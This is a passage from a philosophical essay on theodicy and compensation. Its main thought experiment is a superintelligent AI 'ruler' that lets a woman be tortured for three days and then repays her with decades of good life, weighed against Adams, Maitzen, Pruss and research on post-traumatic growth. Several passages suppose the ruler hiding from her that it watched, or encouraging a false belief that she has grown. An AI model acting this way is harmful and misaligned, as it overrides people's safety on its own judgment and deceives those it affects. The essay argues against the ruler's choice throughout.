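A defender might say that her life is better for having risen so far. Floyd (2019), in *Organic Unities*, describes a principle called *bonum progressionis*, which Chisholm found in the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano. Under this principle, if two situations contain equal amounts of good, the one that gets better is preferable to the one that gets worse. This may well be true, but it only ranks situations that are otherwise equal. A life that goes from 0 to +200 also gets better, without the torture. For the steeper rise to defeat the torture, it would have to be worth 80 more than the gentler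 one. If steep rises were worth that much, we would have a reason to hurt people before benefiting them, which is implausible.

The more promising candidates are goods that have the evil as a part. Floyd's list of good wholes with evil parts includes mercy, forgiveness, self-sacrifice, remorse and courage. He argues that God does not have to eliminate every evil, because these wholes would be lost without their evil parts. He distinguishes a part from a means on the grounds that an end can exist and still be good without the means, while a whole cannot exist without its part. This is an advantage over the gift, but it shows only that a whole might be good despite an evil part, not how good a particular whole is. Floyd is unsure whether his indignation at a person's torture would make a good whole, and admits that the idea might strike some people as strange.

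Suppose the captive is brave throughout the three days. Courage like hers needs something terrible to face, so the torture is part of it. Defeat seems plausible for small evils. A nervous woman who gets through her first public speech may have done something better than if she had felt no fear, even counting the fear. This is much harder to believe about torture. Suppose a neighbour hears the captive on the second day and is about to break down the door. If her courage defeated the torture, getting her out would do her no good, since she would be at least as well off staying there and being brave, yet nobody would tell him to leave her there. And since this kind of torture is meant to break people, many victims would not be able to stay brave for long.

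Moore would have gone further. He thought that courage and compassion were admirable in themselves and that both involve awareness of something bad. We also value watching *King Lear*, but Lear's sufferings are imaginary. If they were real, Moore thought, they would be so bad that no response to them could make the whole good. He concluded that theodicies that appeal to organic unities are "valid in principle" but never succeed in fact. This conclusion seems too strong if it covers the nervous speaker, but it is very plausible for horrors.

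A defender of repair can accept Moore's further view that once an evil exists, it is good for people to pity, hate or endure it. The captive's courage can therefore make a terrible situation much less terrible. If *X* is +40, her three days in the cellar have a value of −40 with courage and −80 without it, so the ruler still had every reason to prevent her captivity.

Reconciliation requires a wrong, so the torture is part of this good too. Two friends who quarrel and make up may become closer than before, and might truthfully say the quarrel was worth having. The captive and the man, however, were strangers. If he comes to understand what he did and she forgives him, that is far better than lasting hatred, but the replacement test requires comparing it with their never having met. The ruler cannot supply this good alone, either. It can arrange a meeting and protect her during it, but the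 man has to repent and she has to want to forgive him.

A change in how she understands her life may have the best chance of defeating the torture. Suppose she becomes a doctor who treats survivors of torture, and comes to regard the three days as the beginning of her vocation. Her medical skill is an effect of what happened, and she might have acquired it in another way, but her first-hand knowledge of what her patients have been through has the torture as a part. If she says years later that she would not change the past, she may mean only that she loves her present life and would not risk losing it, which would not show that anything has defeated the torture. She would have to prefer her life to one with the same work, friends and happiness but no torture and no first-hand knowledge of it. Someone could sincerely prefer that, and then on her later scale *X* would be at least 80. But her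 preference would depend on what she made of the torture, so the ruler could hardly promise it in advance.

Some repairs make defeat less likely. Erasing her memory of the torture would reduce her loss, but it would also remove most of what might have defeated the torture, because she could then neither forgive the man nor draw on the experience in her work.

The torture could be defeated in the world as a whole without being defeated within the captive's own life. Her courage might inspire a million people even though the torture made her own life worse. Zimmerman notes that the debate about organic unities concerns value for the world, not anyone's welfare.

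### When the evil spoils the gift

*X* can also be negative. The captive may learn that the ruler watched the torture, and every pleasure the gift brings her may then feel like compensation for those three days. Chisholm's definition of the defeat of good mirrors his definition of the defeat of evil. The whole defeats the gift only if it is at least as bad as the torture alone, which requires an *X* of −200 or lower. But the ruler's case already fails once *X* falls below −120, because the whole is then worth less than zero and she is worse off than if the ruler had stopped the man and given her nothing.

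The ruler could try to prevent this by never telling her that it watched. She might then enjoy the gift as much as the ruler hoped. But her gratitude would depend on a deception, and she could never forgive the ruler for standing by, because she would not know that it had.

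## Whether the victim's own life is made good: Adams and the critics

Even if the captive's courage inspires a million strangers, she can still ask what good it did her. Adams thinks an account of God's goodness has to include an answer for people in her position. In her 1989 paper, Adams separates two claims that Christians may be making when they call God good. One is that he has made a good world, and the other is that he is good to each person in it. A God who let torture ruin the captive's life for the sake of a better world would not have been good to her, even if the world he made was good.

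Adams argues that most theodicies explain only how evils might serve the world as a whole, and that applying them to a particular victim can make matters worse. She imagines a truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child. It would hardly console him to hear that God had foreseen the accident and accepted it for the sake of a world with the best available balance of moral good over moral evil. That explanation would only give him another reason to doubt that his life was worth living.

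Adams also adapts a thought experiment from the political philosopher John Rawls. People who don't know who they will turn out to be look at various possible worlds, each with its own manager, and decide whether to enter them as human beings. She thinks it would be rational for them to stay out of any world whose all-powerful manager leaves horrors undefeated in the victims' lives. This seems too cautious. If horrors ruined one life in ten million and the rest were wonderful, many sensible people would take the chance. Some might even enter the ruler's territory knowing that they could turn out to be the captive, since she ends up at +120. But they would be judging only whether life there was a good bet, which it could be even if the ruler was wrong to let the man go ahead.

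### From engulfing a horror to defeating it

Adams's own solution runs roughly as follows.

1. God is good to every person he creates, so each person's life will be a great good to that person on the whole.
2. Horrors, by definition, give reason to doubt this.
3. Only goods within the participant's own life can remove the doubt.
4. No package of created goods is great enough to do so.
5. Closeness to God is incommensurate with all created goods and evils, so seeing him face to face after death would be great enough.
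6. People look for meaning in their lives, and God respects this, so he would also give the horror itself a good meaning.

At the fifth step, the good of seeing God "engulfs" the horror, which Adams compares to Chisholm's balancing off. She is inclined to think this alone would make the victim's life a great good to him or her. At the sixth step, God defeats the horror by making it part of the victim's relationship with him. Adams sketches three ways he might do this.

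The first draws on the Christian belief that God himself suffered a horror when Jesus died on the cross. A tortured woman could come to know what that was like for him, either because her pain resembled his or, as some mystics have believed, because she literally felt a share of it.

Adams also suggests that God might thank the victim for her suffering, an idea she takes from the medieval English mystic Julian of Norwich. Julian wrote that God will welcome people to heaven with such thanks, and that their joy at this will be more than all the pain in history could have earned. The suffering is part of this good, since God could not thank someone for suffering she never went through.

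Finally, Adams suggests that suffering may itself be a dim glimpse of God's inner life. Victims seldom recognise it as one, just as a city visitor may see a brown patch in a distant field without realising that it is a cow. Adams thinks that in heaven they would recognise it, and would then not wish the suffering away.

Her 1999 book, which shares the paper's title, adds to these demands. As Thurow (2018) explains in *Mystical Body Theodicy*, the victim must acknowledge the honour and closeness that God gives her and take them to heart, so a good she never learned about would not be enough. Adams also criticises the philosopher John Hick, who thought suffering helps form people's souls. Even if victims learn in the afterlife how their suffering helped others to grow, she says, God should also have been good to them in the part of their lives when they suffered. The ruler's gift fails this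 test because it does nothing for the captive during the three days.

Adams's demands also apply to the man, since he takes part in the horror. The ruler could have saved him from becoming a torturer, and it promises him nothing.

### Whether the victims get enough

Adams believes that everyone will eventually see God. The theologian John Cobb objected that this leaves nothing extra for victims of horrors, who seem to deserve something better than everyone else. Adams answers that their closeness to God will be of a special kind. Thurow doubts that this is adequate compensation if the victim could have had a somewhat different closeness to God without the horror.

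We can state the problem more exactly by describing a life with two numbers, *d* for the person's closeness to God and *w* for the value of everything else. If closeness to God is incommensurately better than anything created, one natural rule is to compare lives by *d* and use *w* only to break ties. The figures below are invented.

| The captive's life | *d* | *w* |
|---|---|---|
| No torture | 10 | 0 |
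| Torture that brings her no closer to God | 10 | −80 |
| Torture that brings her slightly closer to God | 10.1 | −80 |

All these lives are wonderful, so closeness to God has engulfed the torture in every life that contains it. But if the torture brings the victim no closer to God, she would have been better off without it, and God has not defeated it. If it brings her even slightly closer, her life is better than if the man had never touched her, however terrible the torture was. As with the captive's courage, a neighbour who rescued her would then not be helping her. Adams does not say this, and few Christians would accept it. Adams might reply that incommensurate goods can't be ranked this way, but then it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the special closeness was worth the horror.

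Thurow tries to repair Adams's account by adding another good, the victim's contribution to the loving unity that suffering can create. In one of his examples, someone beats up a man called Derek, and then friends and strangers nurse him, help him to get justice and perhaps change the law. Thurow, a Christian, believes that God is joining humanity into a single body with Christ as its head, so he thinks Derek has helped in God's work. This answers Cobb, because not everyone gets to contribute in this way. But if the contribution is worth more than the horror takes away, a rescuer still deprives the victim of something valuable. Many horrors also bring nobody together, as would happen if the man buried the captive's body and nobody ever found out. Thurow accepts that his account does not cover every evil.

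### A "how" without a "why"

Even if God can do everything Adams describes, she has explained only how he could be good to victims, not why he permits horrors. She thinks people can do without knowing why, and compares them to a two-year-old having heart surgery. The child is too young to understand why his mother allows the operation, but he can tell that she loves him because she stays with him through the pain. Adams thinks God's reasons are similarly beyond us, and that closeness to him would reassure us without our knowing them.

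The comparison works only if God has a reason for permitting horrors. The child is right to trust his mother because the operation will save his life. If she had let surgeons cut him open for nothing, holding his hand throughout would not excuse her. Adams agrees that a wise and loving God would not permit horrors for no reason, and claims only that we need not be able to think of one. Beaty (2021) similarly argues in *A Compensatory Response to the Problem of Evil* that God can overcome any horror within the victim's life, but he also assumes that God has morally sufficient reasons for permitting it, even if nobody can list them all.

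In the captive's case, the later gift is the only possible reason for leaving her in the cellar, and Adams never offers the gift as a reason. The ruler could therefore meet Adams's standard in full, and make the captive's life a great good to her, without having justified its decision to leave her there. A defender could say that the ruler is so much cleverer than we are that it must have had a reason we can't grasp. That may be worth considering about a real machine, but it gives up the claim that the later repair justifies the permission.

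### Gleeson's charge

Many philosophers assume that God could be justified in permitting an evil only if it was necessary for a great enough good or to prevent something at least as bad. Adams's *Ignorance, Instrumentality, Compensation, and the Problem of Evil* (2013) finds this assumption among believers and atheists alike. Adams came to agree with the philosopher D. Z. Phillips that such "instrumental" theodicies are a moral failure. They require us to set aside what we already know about horrors and speculate about unknown ways they might make sense. She replaced them with what she called the logic of compensation, in which God heals the victims after death through closeness to himself.

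Gleeson (2015), in *On Letting Go of Theodicy*, argues that Adams's criticisms of other theodicies also apply to her own account. Adams expects victims eventually to see their horrors as points of contact with a suffering God and to stop wishing that they had never happened. Gleeson thinks this is as far removed from the moral reality of horrors as the theodicies she rejects. He also points out that God did not face a hard choice, because God could have created nothing, or a world with no life beyond unfeeling plants, without doing anything evil.

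Adams had partly anticipated the charge in 1989, when she wrote that a defeated horror was still horrendous and might still be unjust, and denied that defeat made it "not so bad after all". On this view, a victim in heaven could see exactly how terrible her torture was and still be glad of what God had made of it. Joshua Thurow defends Adams, arguing that Gleeson's objections either fail or add nothing distinct to the debate, although he has his own doubts about whether the compensation is enough.

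Gleeson (2021) replies in *Horrendous Evil and the Loving God* that his argument stands, and tries to strengthen it. He gives the example of a person who tortures somebody on Monday for the sake of greater goods, and notes that a later change of heart would have to include remorse for the torture. He also denies that his criticism of theodicy depends on God intending the evils, since a theodicy can treat them as evils God merely allows.

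Who is right about Adams depends on what she wants compensation to do. If compensation only explains how God could still be good to someone who has suffered a horror, it doesn't trade the victim's suffering for anything, and Gleeson's charge seems too harsh. The ruler, by contrast, lets the torture happen because the gift will make up for it, which is the kind of exchange that Adams and Gleeson both condemn. It also has no remorse about the three days, since it believes it acted rightly.

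### Whether created goods could ever be enough

If Adams's fourth step is true, the ruler's promise fails, because an AI can give only created goods. Chandra (2007), in *Ontological and Value Incomensuration*, a thesis on Adams's work, reports that Adams thinks God can defeat horrors only because he and his creatures are incommensurate in their being. Even a superintelligence a million times more capable than we are would still be a created being.

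The ruler could not easily defeat a horror in the ways Adams describes, either. It might find a way to feel the captive's pain, but in Adams's account, sharing pain with God is valuable because of how great God is. A fellow survivor could probably offer the captive more understanding than the ruler could. If the ruler thanked the captive for her suffering, she might well ask what it was grateful for, since her suffering had achieved nothing that the ruler needed. And if the torture gave her a glimpse of the ruler's inner life, she would see that the ruler knew what was happening and did nothing to stop it.

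The defender's best reply is that Adams's fourth step is false. As Vitale observes, Adams gives it little support. She says she is convinced of it "in the spirit of Ivan Karamazov", the Dostoevsky character who dwells on the suffering of children. She also gives weight to people's own view of their lives, which counts against the fourth step. She says one person bears easily what crushes another, and mentions the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who astonished a friend by exclaiming on his deathbed that he had had a wonderful life. Suppose a woman who survived torture says the same at ninety, after careful thought, and has never believed in God. Adams could say the woman is mistaken, or that she was close to God without knowing it. Either might be true, but insisting on either would take a good deal of confidence in the theory.

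The defender can add that the ruler has plenty of time. Beaty argues that God has no deadline for achieving what he intends, unlike a president, whom we blame for failing to help people during a term of office. A machine might have centuries. If each extra year of good life is worth +2 to the captive, forty years would balance off the torture at −80, and the ruler could offer many more. But this helps only if years of good life are the kind of good that can outweigh a horror. Adams denies that they are, and if she is right, adding more years would not help.

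Some defenders might say that God will complete what the ruler cannot. On their view, the captive will see God in the end, so nothing that happens in the cellar can permanently ruin her life. But God would presumably do this whether or not the ruler promised her anything, and the man torturing her could use the same excuse.

So the comparison with God does not help the ruler's case. If Adams is right, no machine can give the good that overcomes horrors. If she is wrong, ordinary created goods can sometimes be enough, and we should judge the ruler's gift as we would judge compensation from a government or a rich neighbour. Someone unsure which view is correct should also consider that the ruler could have stopped the man without giving anything up, but instead staked the captive's life on the answer to a disputed philosophical question.

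### Whether people grow through trauma

Without God, the most popular candidate for defeating a horror is personal growth. Many survivors say that what happened to them made them stronger or brought them closer to other people. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth and usually measure it with the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory (Tedeschi and Calhoun 1996). Its 21 items ask people how far their relationships, sense of new possibilities, personal strength, spirituality and appreciation of life have changed because of the trauma. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann 2018) cites an estimate that between 58 and 83 percent of people report growth.

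The inventory is hard to answer accurately from memory. Someone has to judge how close her friendships are now, recall how close they were before the trauma, work out the difference and decide how much of it the trauma caused. A better method is a prospective study, which measures people before a trauma and again afterwards. Since nobody knows in advance who will suffer one, researchers have to test many people and wait.

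In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009) tested undergraduates twice, two months apart, and 122 of the students reported a traumatic event in between. The growth these students reported was generally unrelated to how much their answers had changed between the two tests. On the main measure the correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Students who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed, while those whose scores had improved tended to have become less distressed.

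Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, ran a very similar study over one semester. Of the 282 students who began, 221 returned at the end and 64 reported a trauma. Those 64 students' average score on the main well-being measure, which covers the same areas as the inventory, fell from 95.6 to 91.0. The correlation between reported and measured growth was −0.22, too weak in a group of that size to distinguish from zero. Reported growth again correlated with rising distress (0.43), and also with avoidance, such as refusing to believe that something had happened (0.37).

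One result seems to favour the survivors. When the researchers asked students how they were now and how they had been at the start of the semester, without mentioning trauma, the difference between the two answers agreed fairly well with the measured change (0.67). But both figures are calculated from the same end-of-semester score, which would produce some agreement even if the students remembered the past badly. Their memories were only moderately accurate.

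These studies have an obvious weakness as evidence about horrors, because the students' traumas included car accidents and natural disasters, and only one of the 64 students in the 2019 study reported captivity. A few months may also be too short for growth. Some researchers have followed people for longer or after worse events. *Changing for Better or Worse?* describes a study that tested 479 soldiers before they went to Iraq, 382 five months after deployment and 331 at fifteen months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trauma of War, Illusion of Growth*, soldiers who reported more growth at five months had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress at fifteen, even after the researchers allowed for their early symptoms and the stress they had been through. The researchers did not rule out that some of the growth was real, but it had not protected the soldiers.

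Studies of character also found little growth after adversity. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events* (Gander and Wagner, 2022) measured people's character strengths before and after the first wave of Covid-19. Looking back, people reported changes in 21 of 24 strengths, but the measurements showed changes only in humility and prudence. *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (PsyPost, 2022) describes a study that questioned 499 people four times, about two and a half months apart, on the worst event of the previous two months. The study found no growth in wisdom after any kind of adversity, though people who viewed the event as an outsider might did not become less wise.

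Mangelsdorf and her colleagues combined 122 studies that followed more than 98,000 people over time. The prospective studies showed some gains in self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery. But the gains followed happy events, such as marriage, as well as terrible ones, and in most studies with a control group, people who had been through the event did not differ significantly from those who had not. The researchers found no real growth in meaning or spirituality, which are closest to what Adams thought a horror threatens.

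They also distinguish growth from recovery. A father who loses his only child may withdraw from his friends and later win them back. He has recovered if the friendships end up as close as before, and he has grown only if they become closer. Researchers who first test him when his grief is deepest could easily mistake recovery for growth. For the captive, recovery reduces the −80, while growth might supply some of the extra value that could defeat the torture. It would need to be worth at least 80 to her, and the studies give little reason to expect that much.

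Averages can hide people who do grow. *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma* reviews research that sorts survivors into groups, including one with high reported growth, good coping and little distress. *Examining Associations between Major Negative Life Events*, a year-long study with weekly questions, linked bad events to increases in growth and later well-being, though people's overall level of growth was the same after the events as before. So some survivors may be right that they have grown, but the ruler would still have to know beforehand that the captive would be one of them.

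A defender might answer that a superintelligence could help people to grow far more reliably than chance does. The evidence can't rule this out, and Mangelsdorf and her colleagues deliberately left out studies of therapy. But the captive's report would be a poor guide to whether the ruler had succeeded. Adams requires a real good that the victim recognises. Someone who wrongly believes that torture has made her wiser has not received that good, and a ruler that wanted her to stop complaining would have reason to encourage the belief.

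The editorial *Resilience Isn't Found in Trauma* discusses children who seemed to have come through adversity without psychiatric symptoms. As adults they did as well as their peers in some respects, including staying out of crime, but had a higher risk of emotional disorders and tended to have worse health and less money. The editorial proposes looking for growth in difficulties that people choose, such as training for a marathon or studying for a hard exam, either of which the captive could have done without being held in the cellar.

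## Whether the good could have been given without the horror

The captive does not need to be tortured to enjoy decades of good life. The ruler could stop the man and give her that life the same day. This is probably the strongest objection to the claim that later repair justifies permitting the torture. If the ruler could have given her everything it promises without the torture, the promise doesn't explain why it let the torture happen.

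### Compensating someone and being justified

In Maitzen's example, I hurt you and then pay you. The payment may compensate you, but it doesn't justify what I did, because I could have paid you without hurting you. I might be justified if I had to hurt you to stop you from hurting me or an innocent third person, because then nobody could have had the benefit without the harm. Maitzen concludes that "some necessary connection must hold between the harm and the benefit".

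*Assessing a Revised Compensation Theodicy* describes a kidnapper who promises to pay his victim for the torture after releasing him, and asks whether a thousand euros, a hundred thousand or a million would make this just. No amount seems to be enough. The ruler's defenders can fairly reply that Maitzen's attacker and the kidnapper both do harm, while the ruler only permits it. But the objection also applies to permitting harm. Suppose a rich lifeguard watches a swimmer struggle for ten minutes, then pulls him out and pays off his mortgage. The swimmer may be delighted with the bargain, but the lifeguard could have pulled him out at once and still paid off the mortgage.

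Defenders of "Heaven Swamps Everything" think that a big enough reward justifies permitting a horror as well as compensating for it. Maitzen suspects that they are picturing how people in heaven would feel. Those people hold no grudges and have forgiven everyone, which makes it easy to imagine that no one has anything left to answer for. But forgiving someone doesn't mean that he was justified. We forgive people for what they had no justification for doing, so if the ruler had been justified, the captive would have nothing to forgive.

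The philosopher Eleonore Stump had already stated a condition of this kind for God. In a 1985 paper that Maitzen quotes, she wrote that a good God could allow an evil only if it did the sufferer some good that even he could not bring about in any other way. Maitzen relies on a similar principle, which he takes from the philosopher Jeff Jordan and calls theodical individualism. Under this principle, God permits undeserved and involuntary suffering only if the suffering ultimately *produces* a net benefit for the sufferer. A benefit that merely arrives afterwards does not count. (Maitzen goes on to argue that a guaranteed benefit would abolish our duty to rescue people, which is a separate matter.)

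The benefit must also be large enough. Maitzen imagines that Jack is dying in unbearable pain, and that only his pain could lead Jill, who has always ignored him, to send him a get-well card of her own free will. Jack reads the card just before he dies. The pain was necessary for the card, but the card was nowhere near worth the pain. The ruler's gift has the opposite fault, because it is worth more than the torture but could have been given without it.

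### What even a powerful agent could not give

*Suffering for Redemption* (Stump 1985), a reply to a critic, compares God to the parent of a child with muscular dystrophy. The parent agrees to surgery and therapy that cause the child dreadful pain and may give her only a few more years. Stump says we sympathise with such parents because they act for the child's sake and the extra years are worth the pain. It surely also matters that they have no painless treatment to offer, since we would think very differently of them if they had one and chose the surgery anyway.

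It is harder to think of a benefit that an omnipotent God could not simply give. Stump's candidate is a loving union between God and a human being. As Draper explains in *Wandering in Darkness*, a review of Stump's later book of the same name, Stump argues that people's wills are divided, and that nobody with a divided will can be fully close to God. God could mend the will by force, but then only his own will would remain, and there would be no union. He therefore uses suffering to help people freely stop resisting him. Draper doubts that this works, and asks why the process needs so much suffering on earth but apparently not in heaven.

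Whether or not Stump is right, she has described the right kind of good, because if a union must be free, nobody can impose it. But the ruler's gift consists of things like health, time, company and interesting work, all of which the ruler could give to someone who had never been tortured.

Maitzen (2010), in *On Gellman's Attempted Rescue*, relaxes the condition slightly, requiring the suffering to be necessary for the benefit or, failing that, the best way of getting it. Whether an agent can meet this condition still depends on what else the agent could do. A surgeon in 1840 was justified in cutting off a gangrenous leg while the patient screamed, because he had no anaesthetic. It would be monstrous for a surgeon who has anaesthetic to do the same today. Maitzen makes a similar point in Free Inquiry (2010) about quarantine and triage, in which we let some people suffer for the sake of others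 because our knowledge and medicine are limited, and wish we didn't have to. A more capable superintelligence can therefore excuse fewer harms in this way.

A practical way to apply the condition is to look for a gentler means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for the theory that God permits suffering because it brings people together. Neighbours may grow closer rebuilding their street after a tornado, but if a block party would have brought them just as close, their closeness can't justify the tornado. The same article mentions a reply to the theory that we need misfortune to appreciate what we have: a nightmare about losing one's home would be enough. That reply also applies if the ruler says that the captive will value ordinary mornings more after the cellar, because the ruler could have given her a bad dream instead.

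### The option left out

The ruler defends letting the torture happen and giving her the gift by comparing this with stopping the man and giving her nothing. The ruler would have a case if these were the only options. But stopping the man and giving the gift are separate choices, so it could do both.

| What the ruler does | Where the captive ends up |
|---|---|
| Lets the man torture her and gives her nothing | −80 |
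| Stops the man and gives her nothing | 0 |
| Lets the man torture her and gives her the gift | +120 |
| Stops the man and gives her the gift | +200 |

The defence seems strong only if we overlook the last row. Making the gift less certain doesn't help the defence either. If the ruler has only a 60 percent chance of delivering the gift, the captive's expected total is +40 with the torture and +120 without it, which is still a difference of 80.

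Stopping the man would use none of the ruler's resources, and the captive would then need no healing, so the ruler cannot object that it has too little to be so generous. If a smaller gift takes fewer resources, the ruler could even stop the man, give the captive something worth 120 and keep the rest for somebody else. She would be exactly as well off as under the ruler's plan.

Lancaster-Thomas's teacher lets the children brush against stinging plants and then takes them to a theme park. When one child asks why she isn't helping, she tells them about the treat. She too overlooks an option, which is to clear the plants and take them to the theme park anyway. To check that this is what bothers us, suppose instead that the children wandered into the garden by themselves, and that the treat is a fully paid university education, which each of them would one day think well worth the stings. The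 teacher no longer led them into danger, and the treat is no longer small, but she still has no answer if a child asks why she didn't clear the plants and pay the fees as well.

Now suppose the teacher has no money, and a charity pays for the education of any child who has been badly stung, and no one else. She can't get the children an education without the stings, so her defence is much better than before. Many people would still say she should clear the plants, but they would need a different reason, such as the children's right not to suffer for a benefit they never asked for.

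Lancaster-Thomas thinks that people who appeal to heaven to justify horrors face the same difficulty as the teacher. They would have to explain, for example, why the victims of Fred and Rose West, an English couple who tortured and murdered young women, had to suffer this to get into heaven. Most Christians believe that heaven also contains people who died peacefully in old age, so torture can hardly be necessary for getting in. Lancaster-Thomas also quotes a rule from James Sterba that comes close to the comparison in the table. It says that God must not permit horrors in order to give the victims goods they have no right to, when he has countless unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

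### Whether the ruler may refuse the best option

A defender could reply that the captive has no right to the gift. If the ruler had stopped the man and sent her home with nothing, she would have had no grounds for complaint. The defender could then ask how it can be wrong to leave her at +120 when it would have been all right to leave her at zero.

The puzzle that Joe Horton calls the all or nothing problem has the same structure. Two children are about to die. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. You may save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. But if you are going to lose your arms anyway, it seems wrong to save only one child when you could save both without losing anything more. So saving neither can be permissible while saving only one is wrong, even though saving one has the better result. The ruler is in a similar position. It may keep the gift,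 but if it is going to give the gift away anyway, it can stop the man without giving up anything more.

Horton points out an awkward implication, that someone who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither. *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing* proposes a solution, that saving only one child is wrong but *conditionally* permissible, given that you won't save both. The ruler might similarly argue that, given that it won't both stop the man and give the woman the gift, torture with the gift is better for her than no torture and no gift. But saving only one child is still wrong on this solution, so the argument would not show that it was right to permit the torture. The ruler's case is also worse, because someone who saves one child leaves nobody worse off than if he had done nothing, whereas the ruler leaves a woman to three days of torture that it would otherwise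 have prevented.

Another question is whether the ruler would have given the captive the decades if the man had never taken her. The philosopher Jerome Gellman, defending God against Maitzen, suggested that God brings a person to the highest good he can produce for her, whether or not she suffers a particular harm. Maitzen replied that it is then hard to see how this good could help justify the harm. Likewise, if the ruler would have given the captive the decades anyway, they are no reason for letting the man torture her. If it would have given them only to a victim of torture, the gift depends on the torture only because the ruler chose that condition, just as a father who buys his son a bicycle only after the boy breaks a leg could have bought it without the injury.

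In a few situations the ruler could not give the gift without permitting the torture. Perhaps the law that set up the machine lets it spend money only on victims of crime. Then the ruler is like the teacher who depends on the charity, and the legislators have to explain why they wrote the law that way. Or the captive may be too proud to accept charity and would take the gift only as something owed to her, but a woman who cares that much about how she gets things would probably also care that nobody consulted her. These exceptions are worth checking for in a real case, but the original ruler has no such excuse, because it owns the gift and can give it to anyone.

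### Being compensated as a good that needs the harm

The best way to escape the objection is to find something in the repair that the ruler could not have given without the torture. Pruss (2023), in *Gratuitous evil and compensation*, offers a neat candidate, being compensated. The ruler can give the captive decades of good life without torturing her, but it cannot compensate her for a torture that never happened.

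Pruss uses this to test a definition of "gratuitous evil", meaning evil that God would have no good enough reason to permit. It paraphrases one from the philosopher William Rowe. An evil is gratuitous if there is no good, at least as great as the evil, that God could obtain only by permitting that evil or something equally bad or worse. Pruss's argument, applied to the captive with the ruler in God's place, runs as follows.

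1. The torture is worth −80 and the gift +200.
2. *Receiving the gift as compensation for the torture* is at least as good as the gift.
3. So it is a greater good than the torture is an evil.
4. Nobody can receive compensation for something that didn't happen.
5. So the ruler could obtain this good only by permitting the torture, and the torture is not gratuitous.

Pruss thinks this is much too easy. The same reasoning would justify any evil if the victim later received a larger good. It would also excuse the teacher, since the children could not have visited the theme park *as compensation for being stung* if she had cleared the plants.

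Langtry (1998), in *Structures of Greater Good Theodicies*, describes a similar trick, which pairs any evil with an unrelated good that outweighs it, such as a toothache in Leeds with a wedding in Lima. The combination is good and requires the toothache, but it doesn't justify letting someone have a toothache. To block the trick, Langtry requires that the good that justifies an evil not bring with it another good that could exist without the evil and outweighs it. "Receiving the gift as compensation" fails this condition because it includes the decades of good life, which outweigh the torture and could exist without it.

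Pruss changes the definition instead. He thinks the problem is that God could give the same gift without there being any evil to compensate for, and this seems just as good as giving it as compensation. Under the amended definition, an evil is gratuitous unless it is needed for some good and God could get nothing at least as good without it. The captive's torture is now gratuitous, since the ruler could have given her the decades without the torture.

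### The joke and the mathematicians

The amended definition also has a problem. Alice makes a slightly mean joke about Bob, then repents and asks him to forgive her, and he does. The repentance and forgiveness seem to outweigh the badness of the joke, and Pruss thinks that God needs no further excuse for permitting it. But they are minor goods, and God could easily have made something greater without permitting any evil, such as infinitely many happy mathematicians who enjoy the search for truth forever and cannot do wrong. By the amended definition, Alice's joke is gratuitous, which is hard to believe. A reader of Pruss's post objected that repentance is never minor, and Pruss asked whether this is true even of repentance for something really minor.

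The mathematicians seem irrelevant because God could have both them and Alice's repentance. If the joke is worth −1, the repentance and forgiveness +3 and the mathematicians *M*, then God can have *M* without the joke or *M* + 2 with it. When we hold the other goods fixed in this way, the joke passes. The captive's torture still fails, because the ruler can have 200 without the torture or 200 − 80 = 120 with it. So we can reject Pruss's first definition without condemning Alice's joke.

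Pruss considers a different solution, that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. If the happiness of the mathematicians is incommensurable with Alice's repentance, then it isn't "at least as good", and the joke is no longer gratuitous. But Pruss sees that this makes the original argument viable again. A gift given for nothing might also be incommensurable with the same gift given as compensation. God then could not get anything at least as good as the compensation without the evil, and compensation alone would be enough for a theodicy. Pruss is "not comfortable" with this conclusion but thinks there is something to it.

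The solution is hard to accept because it would make some obvious comparisons impossible. If one woman's house burns down and her insurers pay her £300,000, while her neighbour wins £300,000 and keeps her house, the neighbour has clearly done better. The solution would also do little to defend the ruler. If the two lives are incommensurable, the captive is no better off with the torture and the gift than with the gift alone, so her welfare gives the ruler no reason to choose the option that includes torture.

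### What being compensated would have to be worth

The other way to save the argument is to say that being compensated has some value, *c*, beyond the value of the gift. This value is one candidate for the *X* in Chisholm's test. The captive then ends up at 120 + *c*, which is better than the +200 she would have had without the torture only if being compensated is good enough in itself to outweigh the three days of torture (*c* > 80).

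Being compensated may well have some value of its own. A worker who has lost a finger in a machine may care more about the employer's admission of fault than about the cheque. But the admission matters so much because the employer has treated him badly and he needs someone to say so, which means it removes part of the harm. An uninjured worker doesn't need such an admission and is no worse off without one.

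Suppose two sisters each receive £1 million. One inherits it from an aunt, and the other gets it, with a sincere letter of apology, from a company whose lorry crushed her leg. If *c* were large enough to help the ruler, the uninjured sister would have reason to envy the injured one.

For very small harms, this may not be absurd. If someone treads on your toe and is charming about it, you might be glad it happened, so perhaps *c* is +2 and the sore toe −1. But a *c* of that size is too small to outweigh the captive's torture. The defender could say that *c* grows with the harm and always exceeds it, but then the captive would be better off with four days of torture than with three, provided the ruler compensated her for the fourth.

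There is also reason to think *c* would be unusually small in her case. Suppose a husband forgets his wife's birthday and makes up for it so sweetly that she ends up happier than if he had remembered. If she learns that he forgot on purpose so that he could make it up to her, the gesture will no longer make her happy. Amends seem to be valuable partly because the person making them wishes they weren't needed. A ruler that permits the torture in order to compensate the captive doesn't wish that, which spoils the good that was supposed to justify permitting the torture.

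*Assessing a Revised Compensation Theodicy* raises another difficulty with a case in which the kidnapper's victim goes home to a society that gives everyone enough money at forty for a life of bliss. His share doesn't compensate him for the torture, because he would have had the money anyway. Heaven has the same problem if everyone goes there. The ruler could avoid the problem by giving good decades only to victims, but it would then be withholding them from everyone else just so that they would count as compensation.

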